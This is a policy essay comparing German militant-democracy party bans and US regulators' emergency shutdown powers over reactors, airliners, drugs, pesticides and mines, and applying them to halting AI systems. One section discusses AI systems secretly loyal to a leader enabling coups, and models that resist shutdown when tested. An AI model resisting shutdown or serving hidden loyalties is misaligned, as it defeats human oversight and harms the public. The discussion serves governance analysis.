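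The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?* observes that Loewenstein was responding pragmatically to fascism and never systematically justified the doctrine. The philosopher Karl Popper came closer to a justification in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His paradox of tolerance is that the intolerant will destroy a society that tolerates everyone without limit, and tolerance with it. Popper added, in a qualification often omitted when the paradox is quoted, that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He still claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, because their followers might reject argument and respond to it with fists or pistols. Popper would therefore wait until ordinary means fail, whereas Loewenstein thought that delay had ruined Weimar. Neither gave much attention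 to who should decide when suppression is justified.

### Standing powers under the Basic Law

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, settled that question for political parties. Under Article 21, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order, or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can make this finding, and six of the eight judges responsible must agree. The federal government, the Bundestag (the elected parliament) or the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) can apply for a ruling. The party keeps its legal status until the court finds it unconstitutional. A ban then dissolves the party and forbids successors, and the party's legislators lose their seats. It usually also includes confiscation of the party's property.

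The free democratic basic order is narrower than the constitution as a whole. The court now defines it by human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, so a party may campaign against capitalism, the European Union or most of the constitution's text.

Article 18 applies a similar idea to individuals. Someone who abuses freedoms such as expression or assembly to fight the basic order can forfeit them, but again only the Constitutional Court can order this. Governments have applied four times, each time without success.

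Ordinary associations have less protection, because an interior minister can ban one first and defend the decision in court later. In July 2024 the federal minister banned the company behind the far-right magazine *Compact*. A court let the magazine resume publication a month later and annulled the ban in June 2025. Whether a group counts as a party can therefore decide whether it is banned. In 1994 the Constitutional Court held that two neo-Nazi groups did not qualify as parties, and within months interior ministries banned both.

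The domestic intelligence service, the Office for the Protection of the Constitution, monitors extremist groups continuously. Federal and state offices can use informants and other covert methods when they have sufficient grounds, but they cannot arrest anyone or close a party. They classify groups by the strength of the evidence, from suspected to confirmed extremist, and a group can challenge its classification in court.

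This observation does harm even when it leads to nothing. Under a 1972 decree, authorities checked some 3.5 million people, mostly applicants for public jobs, for extremist links and rejected roughly 1,250 applicants.

### Bans and refusals

The court has decided five major cases under Article 21.

| Party | Application | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist Reich Party (SRP) | November 1951 | October 1952 | Banned |
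| Communist Party (KPD) | November 1951 | August 1956 | Banned |
| National Democratic Party (NPD) | January 2001 | March 2003 | Case discontinued |
| NPD | December 2013 | January 2017 | Ban refused |
| Die Heimat (the renamed NPD) | July 2019 | January 2024 | No state funding for six years |

The SRP was the easiest case. Former Nazis led it, it imitated the Nazi party's organisation, and it had won 11 per cent of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. Even so, the case took eleven months. In July 1952 the court issued an interim order that stopped the party's public campaigning before the final judgement.

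The KPD case took almost five years. By 1953, while it was pending, the party's share of the vote had fallen to 2.2 per cent, from 5.7 per cent in 1949. The court held that objectionable beliefs alone do not make a party unconstitutional. The party must also have an actively aggressive attitude towards the existing order, but it need not have any prospect of success. Prosecutors then pursued many thousands of people for supporting the party or its alleged front organisations. A new communist party appeared in 1968, and the government did not seek to ban it.

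The first NPD case collapsed because about 30 of the roughly 200 people on the party's federal and state executives had been informants for the intelligence service. Three judges concluded that the state could not fairly prosecute a party while it had agents in the leadership, and that nobody could tell which of the party's statements were its own. Four judges wanted to continue, but continuing required six votes. The states withdrew their informants from the leadership before the Bundesrat tried again.

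In 2017 the court found that the NPD wanted to replace the constitutional order with an ethnically defined state that violated human dignity, and that it was working systematically towards this. The court refused the ban because the party had no realistic prospect of success. Applicants must now show specific and weighty indications that it is at least possible for the party to achieve its aims. The judges consider membership, election results, organisation and influence, and also whether the party creates a climate of fear. The NPD had about 6,000 members and no seats in any state parliament. The court expressly abandoned its 1956 position, and the KPD might well have survived under the new test.

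This test is met if success is possible, even without an imminent danger. The state can therefore act well before a takeover, but it must tolerate groups that are merely repellent.

The judges had hinted that the legislature could create milder sanctions, and within months parliament amended Article 21 so that the court could exclude an anti-constitutional party from public funding. The party must have the hostile aim and take planned action towards it, but it need not have the potential to succeed. The court applied the rule to Die Heimat in 2024. By then the party won too few votes to qualify for direct payments, so it mainly lost tax advantages. Unlike a ban, the exclusion lapses after six years unless the court extends it on a new application.

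### The dispute over the AfD

The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) presents the opposite problem. It received 20.8 per cent of the vote in the federal election of February 2025 and won the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, so its potential to succeed is not seriously in doubt. The dispute is about its aims and whether a ban would be wise.

The federal intelligence office classified the whole AfD as confirmed extremist in May 2025, then suspended the label within days after the party sued. In June 2026 a civil liberties organisation, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, concluded in a report of about 1,500 pages that the party is unconstitutional (*Bundestagsabgeordnete drängen nach Gutachten auf AfD-Verbotsprüfung*, 2026). More than a thousand jurists then demanded an immediate application for a ban (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*,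 2026). Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, thinks a ban has no chance and calls the attempt unwise (n-tv, *Ex-Verfassungsgerichtspräsident fordert Ende der AfD-Verbotsdebatte*, 2026).

Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* shows that politicians' views on a ban do not divide strictly by party. Chancellor Friedrich Merz is sceptical. Within his party, Hendrik Wüst, the premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, wants federal and state experts to examine every legal option, while Boris Rhein, the premier of Hesse, fears years of litigation that ends like the NPD case. Defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, propose a case focused on four eastern branches, since the court can limit a ban to an independent part of a party. In a May 2026 poll, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

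On 8 December ten states announced plans to pool their evidence on the AfD, while others warned against seeking a ban, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen*. The announcement coincided with the election of Ulrich Siegmund as the first AfD head of a state government, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026). *Bei der IMK steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* notes that, as a result, an AfD interior minister from Saxony-Anhalt could by spring be attending the conference where interior ministers coordinate security policy. That state's interior ministry also runs the intelligence office that classified the local AfD as extremist.

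The NPD and AfD cases together show that, under the 2017 test, the court will not ban a party while it is small, but once the party is large, a ban would exclude millions of voters. The period in between may be short, and few people will recognise it at the time.

### Objections to militant democracy

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman, in *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017), argue that any decision about who counts as an enemy of democracy is unavoidably arbitrary. Democracies settle disputes by letting their members decide, but they can't settle membership this way, because someone must first decide who may take part. Whoever names the enemies of democracy therefore holds a power that no democratic procedure can justify, and can use it against rivals, which would produce the kind of exclusion that militant democracy was supposed to prevent.

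The objection is powerful against the Czechoslovak statute, under which the government's opinion was enough to ban a party. It is weaker against the German procedure, where a party's rivals can only apply for a ban, judges decide by published criteria, and two attempts to ban the NPD failed. The government still has some discretion because it chooses which parties to take to court, but prosecutors have similar discretion, and few people consider that a reason to abolish criminal law.

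In *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014), Alexander Kirshner accepts more of the criticism. He argues that antidemocrats keep a legitimate claim to take part in politics, so restricting them always wrongs someone, even when justified. In his view, the state may stop them from violating other people's democratic rights, but may not remove them to improve the quality of public life. It should use the narrowest measure that works and aim to let them back into politics. The 2024 funding exclusion is suitably narrow and temporary, but Kirshner would presumably have doubts about it because it rests so heavily on the party's aims.

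Jan-Werner Müller has written about situations in which antidemocrats already govern. Such a government will not bring a case against itself and may have filled the courts with its allies. In *Should the EU Protect Democracy and the Rule of Law inside Member States?* (2015), Müller defends outside intervention. He has also proposed an independent European commission that would watch member states for antidemocratic changes and could trigger sanctions.

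Anthoula Malkopoulou and Ludvig Norman, in *Three Models of Democratic Self-Defence* (2018), reject the assumption that the alternative to militant democracy is doing nothing. They contrast militant democracy with a procedural model, associated with the jurist Hans Kelsen, which keeps political competition open to everyone, and with a social model, drawn from the Weimar jurist Hermann Heller, which they prefer. On the social model, welfare and political inclusion protect democracy by making citizens equal enough to have a stake in it. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, similarly finds that Loewenstein's thought is conservative in a way that can harm democracy. The social model is persuasive as a long-term policy, but it gives little guidance to a court deciding whether to ban a party.

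Bans may also fail to keep a party's politicians out of power. Turkey's constitutional court dissolved the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998, soon after it had led the government. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the decision in February 2003, reasoning that a state need not wait for such a party to seize power before acting. A month later a former member, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, became prime minister at the head of a new party.

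### Companies, officials and AI systems

Militant democracy suggests restricting an AI system if it could deprive a society of the means to correct its mistakes later, whereas product safety law is concerned with how many people something might injure. Loewenstein and the drafters of the Basic Law had movements and voters in mind, so their doctrine applies to AI only by analogy. Its conditions include a hostile aim, a real capacity to succeed, and a decision by a court. How well these fit depends on whether the threat comes from a company, an official or the AI system itself.

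Germany protects parties so heavily because a ban takes a choice away from voters. A company has no comparable claim to compete for public power, and software has even less of one. Most of Kirshner's concern therefore doesn't apply, and a lower threshold than Article 21's seems defensible for shutting down a model. It could perhaps be closer to the one for associations, where a minister acts and a court reviews the decision within weeks. The concern still partly applies when millions of people use a model to find information and write, since cutting it off also restricts their speech.

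A company may well become able to overpower public institutions, but it will usually lack the hostile aim. It can become too important to regulate without wanting to abolish anything. Competition law and licensing suit this case better because they don't require proof of hostility. The exception would be a developer that secretly trained its models to serve its own leaders and then sold them to ministries and armies. Only an inspector with regular access to the developer's training records would be likely to discover this.

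The danger from officials is easier to underestimate. Anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and civil servants, who can block the attempt if enough of them refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that AI systems doing this work would remove that check if the systems were loyal to one leader. The danger would grow if the loyalty were hidden, or if a small group had exclusive access to the strongest systems. The paper proposes that AI developers and governments establish rules against such uses, audit systems for secret loyalties and share access among several institutions.

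Here the aim and the capacity could both be present, but the third condition is a problem. In Germany, only political bodies can apply for a party ban. In most countries, the executive would issue a shutdown order for AI, and in this case the executive is the threat. Müller's point about captured governments applies here. A legislature or court would need its own right to start proceedings, its own technical staff, and an operator who obeys it. All this has to exist before the attempt, so an emergency power held by the executive would be nearly useless.

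The hostile aim is the hardest condition to interpret for an AI system that acts against its operators. A regulator could avoid asking whether the system wants anything by relying on what it repeatedly does when someone tries to stop it, much as the German court infers a party's aims partly from its supporters' behaviour. The first NPD case shows a weakness in such evidence. If testers have coaxed a model into resisting shutdown, a court will reasonably ask how much of the behaviour came from the testers.

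The capacity of a system is easier to test, but it changes quickly. A party grows over years and in public, and elections measure its strength. A new version could make a harmless model dangerous between two inspections. The gap between too weak to ban and too strong to ban is therefore more worrying for AI systems than for parties. Waiting for proof of potential would be reasonable only if testing were continuous. A five-year case like the KPD's would take too long to be useful, though the interim order against the SRP suggests how a court could remain involved. A regulator might stop a system for a few days on evidence of capacity alone, and then have to show a judge evidence of hostile conduct to extend the stop.

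### The shutdown power as a threat

Päts took a power meant to save Estonian democracy and used it against the people most likely to defeat him. A government with the authority to switch off AI systems could do the same more discreetly. Shortly before an election, it could disable a model that opposition campaigns and journalists depend on. It could also threaten a developer that refuses to help with surveillance. A company that fears a shutdown order may quietly comply before one is issued. Such suspicions have already arisen, with a complaint that Washington singled out one developer in June 2026.

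A statute can reduce this risk by defining its targets generally. Loewenstein noted that most anti-extremist laws avoided naming a party, and that public anger made the Swiss rewrite a bill that had named the Communists. But general wording did not prevent selective use in the 1930s. And because only a few companies run frontier models, a definition based on computing power or capability could easily cover just one of them.

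Exemptions for the state's own systems would be more dangerous. Governments will want to keep military and intelligence models running during an emergency, often for good reasons. But an order that stops everyone else's models leaves the executive with the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues identify as a risk factor for a coup. To protect self-government, a shutdown law would therefore have to cover government systems too, or put any that keep running under the joint control of people who do not all answer to the official who gave the order.

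## Regulators that license and can also halt: reactors, aircraft, drugs, pesticides and mines

American regulators have been able to stop reactors, airliners, medicines, pesticides and mines for about half a century. These agencies only have to show a danger, whereas an applicant for a German party ban has to show a hostile aim. They also know their industries well, because they approve the products or inspect the sites long before anything goes wrong. Even so, only the mine inspectors use the power readily, and the other agencies have gone years or decades without using it. In the two best-documented cases, a reactor in Ohio and the Boeing 737 MAX, officials held back although they already had evidence of a serious fault.

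### Orders to shut a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States and keeps inspectors permanently at each operating plant. eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders* allows the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence if it alleges a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other facts sufficient to justify the action. The licensee normally has twenty days to answer and demand a hearing. If public health or safety requires it, or if the violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order effective immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

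A company can ask the presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. NRC staff then have five days to respond and must show adequate evidence. The presiding officer may not pause the order in the meantime. Even if the company wins, the order stays in force until the commissioners have considered the matter. Reactor owners know in advance that an order will stay in force during review, whereas judges decided case by case to keep the American tariffs of 2025 in force while courts reviewed them.

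Such orders can be hard on the people they target. In January 2006 the NRC barred David Geisen, a former employee of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, from the nuclear industry for five years, effective immediately, according to the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). A licensing board set the ban aside in 2009, after he had served more than three and a half years of it.

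The NRC issued the best-known shutdown order after its regional office learned on 24 March 1987 that control room operators at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, had been sleeping on duty. A week later the agency gave the plant 36 hours to shut down its one running reactor, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or neglected their duties for at least five months, mostly on the night shift, and their managers either knew or should have known. The agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), though nobody alleged a fault in the reactor. An AI regulator could use the same ground against a developer that switched off its own monitoring, without proving that any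 model was dangerous.

The NRC had already issued eight notices of violation to Peach Bottom between 1970 and 1987, and the company had paid $485,000 in penalties, according to the audit *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*. Restarting the plant took much longer than stopping it. The company first had to submit a detailed plan for complying with the rules, and the commissioners lifted the order in April 1989 by three votes to none, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The audit's title indicates that the NRC had no settled criteria for this decision, the same gap that Perez found in AI governance instruments.

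Because the NRC also has milder sanctions, it can respond to similar conduct very differently. When security guards at Peach Bottom later fell asleep on duty, it issued a "White" finding, the second-lowest grade on a four-colour scale, and did not fine the company or reduce the plant's power. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* mocks the leniency but concedes that the cases differed, because the operators in 1987 had slept deliberately and their managers had tolerated it.

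The NRC rarely orders operating reactors to shut down, even counting orders about faulty equipment. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, seems to leave those out, and lists Peach Bottom as the only enforcement order to shut down an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years. In March 1979 the NRC gave five reactors 48 hours to shut down because an engineering firm had used a computer program that let some predicted earthquake loads cancel out others. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), staff learned of the error on 8 March and issued the orders on 13 March, after a partial recalculation put several pipes above their stress limits, although nobody had found a broken pipe. In July 1983 the NRC gave five more reactors 30 days to shut down for inspection, after its experts had reported cracked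 pipes at at least 11 others (The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*).

Shutdown orders are rare partly because reactors often stop without them. Each licence contains technical specifications, such as limits on how much coolant may leak. An operator who finds the plant outside one of these limits has to fix the problem within a set time or shut down. Operators do this routinely, and no official has to decide anything. A licence for a frontier model could work similarly, for instance by requiring the developer to suspend the model within an hour if its monitoring fails.

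### The order that the NRC drafted and did not issue

Davis-Besse's licence allowed no leakage through the reactor's pressure boundary, but this condition was useless while nobody could tell whether the plant met it.

In the spring of 2001, the owner of another plant found large cracks running around several nozzles in its reactor head, the thick steel lid of the vessel. A nozzle with such a crack could snap off and let the cooling water escape. The NRC and the industry identified twelve reactors, including Davis-Besse, that already had cracked nozzles or were highly susceptible to them. In August the NRC asked their owners to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March.

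The evidence against waiting was strong. According to GAO, all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and three had the dangerous kind of crack. FirstEnergy had not recently inspected all its nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that a leak was likely. In September, NRC staff concluded that the plant failed four of the five safety principles they were applying. They drafted a shutdown order and sent it to the commissioners in November. The NRC then told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days.

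On 7 March 2002, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the reactor head. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through six inches of carbon steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick, which had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The plant stayed shut for two years.

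The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about FirstEnergy's costs had largely driven the delay, and that the staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before closing a plant. The agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that both findings were wrong. The relevant experts had unanimously agreed that waiting until February raised no significant safety concern, and the cracks turned out to be within the range they had predicted. Meserve called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the decision by the corrosion, since nobody at the agency had known about it.

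Meserve has a point about the corrosion, since the draft order concerned cracks. But much of GAO's criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. The NRC had no guidance on when to shut down a plant, so its staff borrowed the guidance for licence amendments, and the agency took a year to explain the decision to FirstEnergy. GAO's consultants found that the NRC's risk estimate was too low, and even that estimate exceeded the level the agency normally accepted. Staff also believed they could not enforce the ban on leakage without direct proof of a leak, which they could get only by shutting the plant down, a problem GAO calls a Catch-22. Meserve answers that the draft order relied on a potentially hazardous condition, so the staff did not need to prove a violation. The rule allows this, and the NRC had acted on cracks at other plants in 1983. So the NRC probably had the legal authority to close Davis-Besse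 in December and chose to negotiate.

The failure to inspect properly did more harm than the delay. The compromise kept the plant running for 47 more days, but the acid had probably been corroding the reactor head for several years. During that time NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the head and air monitors clogged with it, but they didn't understand what it could mean and did not fully report it. The agency considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it inspected the plant less. The leak that caused the damage was an estimated 0.025 gallons a minute, far below the one gallon a minute that the NRC allowed from unidentified sources. France had responded to similar cracking years earlier with more thorough inspections, and plants there were replacing their reactor heads.

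### The 737 MAX

An aircraft maker needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before American airlines can fly a new design. The FAA cannot check every component itself, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to approve many of them on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX included software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots.

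The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it let Boeing give the final approval, according to findings by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in Insurance Journal (2020). FAA certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, when some of them first saw how it worked as a whole. The inspector general later blamed the FAA's guidance and certification processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS (AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021)).

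| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the MAX |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing 189 |
| November 2018 | The FAA reminds pilots how to counter an unwanted nose-down movement |
| December 2018 | An FAA analysis predicts 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 |
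| 11 March 2019 | China grounds the MAX and Indonesia follows; the FAA declares it airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Singapore and Australia ground it, then Britain, Germany, France, Ireland and others; the FAA finds "no basis" for doing so |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada grounds it, then the United States at 3 p.m. |
| 18 November 2020 | The FAA allows it to fly again |

The December prediction, which appears in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), covered the decades that the fleet would fly. It amounted to a small risk for the few months that Boeing expected to need for new software, and the FAA relied on pilots to cope until then. Like the NRC at Davis-Besse, the FAA used an uncertain estimate to justify waiting for a repair that the company had already scheduled. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered nearly 150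 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

New evidence from Boeing persuaded the FAA to ground the fleet on 13 March, three days after the crash. Boeing called that morning to share a comparison of the two planes' flight paths and describe a part recovered from the wreckage. The part showed that the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS can activate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the acting administrator that they had to ground the fleet, and the FAA issued the order that afternoon.

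Other countries grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did, though they had no better data. They wanted enough evidence to let the plane fly, while the FAA wanted enough evidence to stop it. Two crashes of a new model within five months, in similar circumstances, seem a good enough reason to ground it for a few days. The FAA has taken this view in other cases. It grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents, before anyone had found the cause, and it grounded most 737 MAX 9s in January 2024, the day after a panel blew out of one in flight.

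### A diabetes drug and a weedkiller

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a medicine before a company can sell it, and withdrawing that approval can take years. The FDA proposed withdrawing its approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 and did so in April 2023. But the law lets the US health secretary suspend an approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to public health. The secretary may not delegate this finding, even to the FDA.

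Joseph Califano did so in July 1977 for phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. By most accounts, this is the only time a secretary has used the power against a human medicine. FDA advisers had already recommended removing the drug the previous autumn, and a consumer group had petitioned for its suspension in April. Califano gave doctors about three months to move patients to other treatments, because stopping a diabetes drug abruptly is also dangerous. Doctors who wanted to keep prescribing it sued, but a federal court refused to block the suspension, and the FDA completed the ordinary withdrawal in November 1978. Under the FDA's definition, a hazard can be imminent at any point in the chain of events that may lead to harm, so officials do not have to wait for injuries. This trigger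 is much earlier than Ackerman's, which required an attack that had already killed many people.

The secretary rarely needs the power because drug companies tend to withdraw dangerous products themselves. Merck took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in September 2004 without an order. A company that kept selling a drug after the FDA had called it dangerous would risk large lawsuits and damage to its reputation.

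The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides and can cancel a registration after a hearing. If a product would be too dangerous to use during that procedure, the agency can suspend it, and in an emergency it can do so before any hearing. Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024) notes that the agency must meet a heightened burden for an emergency suspension. On 6 August 2024 the EPA (2024) announced one for DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops like broccoli and onions. The agency was concerned that exposure during pregnancy could change unborn babies' thyroid hormone levels, and studies link such changes to low birth weight and impaired brain development. AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that the ban on sale, distribution and use took effect the next day.

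The EPA called its ban on the weedkiller Dacthal its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. SEJ's *EPA Issues Emergency Ban Of Weedkiller Dacthal, Citing Risks To Unborn* names the fumigant EDB in 1983 as the previous case, but the agency also suspended the herbicide dinoseb in 1986, which fits "almost 40 years" better. The only notable case before these was in 1979.

The order took effect overnight, but the EPA had needed years to reach it. As Food Safety Magazine recounts, the manufacturer, AMVAC, had failed for almost ten years to submit all the data that the agency required. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study in August 2022, and in May 2023 the EPA published an assessment that found health risks even for workers with protective equipment. The agency also suspended AMVAC's registration for a while because other data were missing. In November 2023, six months after its own assessment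 had found the product unsafe, it lifted the suspension because the company had supplied enough data. The emergency order followed nine months later, and AMVAC soon gave up its remaining registrations. The duty to submit data eventually exposed the danger, so the standing regime worked, but very slowly.

### What mine inspectors do differently

Federal mine inspectors often stop work. They examine every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice, without warning the operator. An inspector who finds an imminent danger must order everyone out of the affected area, except the people needed to remove the danger. The Mine Act of 1977 defines imminent danger as a condition or practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before the operator can correct it. Examples include an unsupported roof, a build-up of methane, and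 a miner working at height without a harness. In a typical year, inspectors issue hundreds of these orders among roughly 13,000 mines, and many more withdrawal orders on other grounds.

The table puts the seven questions to all five regimes and adds a row on how often officials use the power.

| Question | Reactor | Airliner | Medicine | Pesticide | Mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Violation or hazardous condition | Safety emergency | Imminent hazard to health | Imminent hazard, with no time for a hearing | Likely death or serious injury before repair |
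| Decider | Commissioners or senior staff | FAA administrator | Health secretary in person | EPA administrator | Inspector on site |
| Evidence | More than suspicion | Crash data, for the MAX | Patient deaths, for phenformin | The company's own study, for DCPA | What the inspector sees and measures |
| Speed | A week at Peach Bottom | Three days after the second MAX crash | Three months after the petition | Two years after the study | Minutes |
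| Reach | One plant | Every aircraft of the type | Nearly all sales | All sale and use | The dangerous area |
| Review | Agency hearing afterwards | Federal appeals court | Expedited hearing afterwards | Expedited hearing afterwards | Independent commission afterwards |
| End | NRC approves restart | FAA approves the repair | Final withdrawal | Final cancellation | Inspector finds the danger gone |
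| Use | Rare | A few times since 1979 | Once | A few times since 1979 | Hundreds a year |

The disruption a stop causes probably explains most of the difference. An inspector who closes one tunnel for an afternoon slightly reduces the mine's output. A secretary who suspends a drug removes it from every patient in the country, and an administrator who grounds an airliner model strands passengers on several continents, so both will want to be very sure before they act. These larger decisions also go to senior officials, who have more to lose from a mistake and hear about the danger through several layers of staff. Bahrami, for example, said he was not familiar with the details of the FAA's crash analysis.

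Two other features make the inspector's job easier. The Mine Act requires the inspector to issue the order once he or she has found the danger, so there is nothing to negotiate. The inspector can also usually see the danger and, later, that it has gone, whereas nobody could see the cavity at Davis-Besse while the reactor was running.

How often regulators use a power does not show how well it works, however. Inspectors had ordered miners out of parts of the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia dozens of times in the year or so before an explosion there killed 29 people in April 2010. Each order dealt with one hazard, and the operator then carried on as before. A rarely used power may be unnecessary, or regulators may be afraid to use it, but it can also influence companies without being used. FirstEnergy brought its shutdown forward by six weeks because it knew about the draft order, and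 drug companies may withdraw products partly because they expect to lose a fight with the FDA.

For AI, the comparison favours giving low-ranking officials the power to order small, short stops. An inspector at a developer might suspend one experiment, or one model's internet access, for a day. If the only available order takes a whole model away from millions of users, a regulator will probably delay, as the FAA did before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019.

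### What inspection is worth

An emergency power costs little until someone uses it, while inspectors cost money every year. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A dangerous model left in use does 1,000 units of damage, and halting a safe one wastes 20 units. A government with only an emergency power waits for outside warnings, such as user complaints. It catches 6 of the dangerous models and halts 10 per cent of the safe ones. A government with inspectors catches 9 and halts 2 per cent of the safe ones.

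| | Outside alarm | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 4 | 1 |
| Damage from missed models | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Safe models halted | 99 | About 20 |
| Cost of needless halts | 1,980 | About 400 |
| Total cost | 5,980 | About 1,400 |

Inspection saves about 4,600 units across 1,000 models, so it is worthwhile if it uses less than about 4.6 units per model. For comparison, never halting anything would lose 10,000 units.

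Two-thirds of the saving comes from the three additional dangerous models that inspectors catch. If they caught only 6, like the alarm, but still halted fewer safe models, inspection would be worth only 1.6 units per model. The result also depends heavily on how much damage a missed model does and how common dangerous models are. If a missed model did 10,000 units of damage, inspection would be worth almost 32 units per model. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, it would be worth about 1.9. People who disagree about licensing frontier AI often disagree about these two numbers, and nobody has measured either. Assuming that inspectors catch nine in ten is also generous, since the NRC had inspectors at Davis-Besse throughout.

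A government could use both methods, but with these numbers the combination is worse than inspection alone. Inspection leaves one dangerous model in use. If the alarm works independently of the inspections, it has a 60 per cent chance of catching that model, so it prevents 600 units of damage on average. It would also halt about 97 additional safe models, a loss of about 1,940 units. So a government with good inspectors should demand stronger evidence for an emergency halt than a government without them. The combination becomes better than inspection alone if a missed model would do more than about 3,200 units of damage, which people worried about catastrophe will think quite likely.

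The example also assumes that inspectors act on what they find. If they became so friendly with developers that they stopped only 4 of the dangerous models and no safe ones, the total cost would be 6,000 units. The outside alarm would then be slightly better, even without counting the inspectors' pay.

### Capture, delay and reluctance

Regulatory capture means an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote its report on the MAX, thinks this happened to the FAA. Bahrami started his career at McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, then spent more than two decades at the FAA and four years at the industry's trade association. He returned to the FAA as head of safety in 2017, after it had certified the MAX. Capture may also have continued after the crashes. The Senate Commerce Committee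 found that Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, which were part of recertifying the plane.

Sam Graves and Garret Graves, two senior Republicans on the House committee, drew a milder conclusion in a statement that AJOT published. They said the FAA had followed its process, but that it and Boeing had to re-examine the assumptions behind its decisions. An unfinished FAA review from February 2019 also found that Boeing had broken no rules. This is compatible with capture, because an industry can influence the rules themselves. But capture can't be the whole explanation, because the FAA grounded the 787 promptly in 2013, when it was just as close to Boeing. The FAA's engineers also did not understand MCAS, which matters at least as much, since even a hostile regulator could not have stopped a fault it didn't know about.

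AI regulators would be more vulnerable on both counts. Governments can't match what developers pay the specialists who can judge a frontier model, so a regulator would have to delegate some of the testing. On the 737 MAX, the FAA handed back to Boeing the review of a new system that could act without a pilot's command, which suggests that an AI regulator should at least keep for itself the testing of anything new that can act without a human command.

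Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for pesticides. DCPA had been on the market for decades, so two more years added relatively little to that time, though they still mattered to the families affected. A frontier model may be obsolete within a year. One remedy is to make the stop automatic when a company misses a deadline. A developer that withheld test results would then lose permission to run its model until it supplied them. The EPA had this kind of power over AMVAC but took almost a decade to use it.

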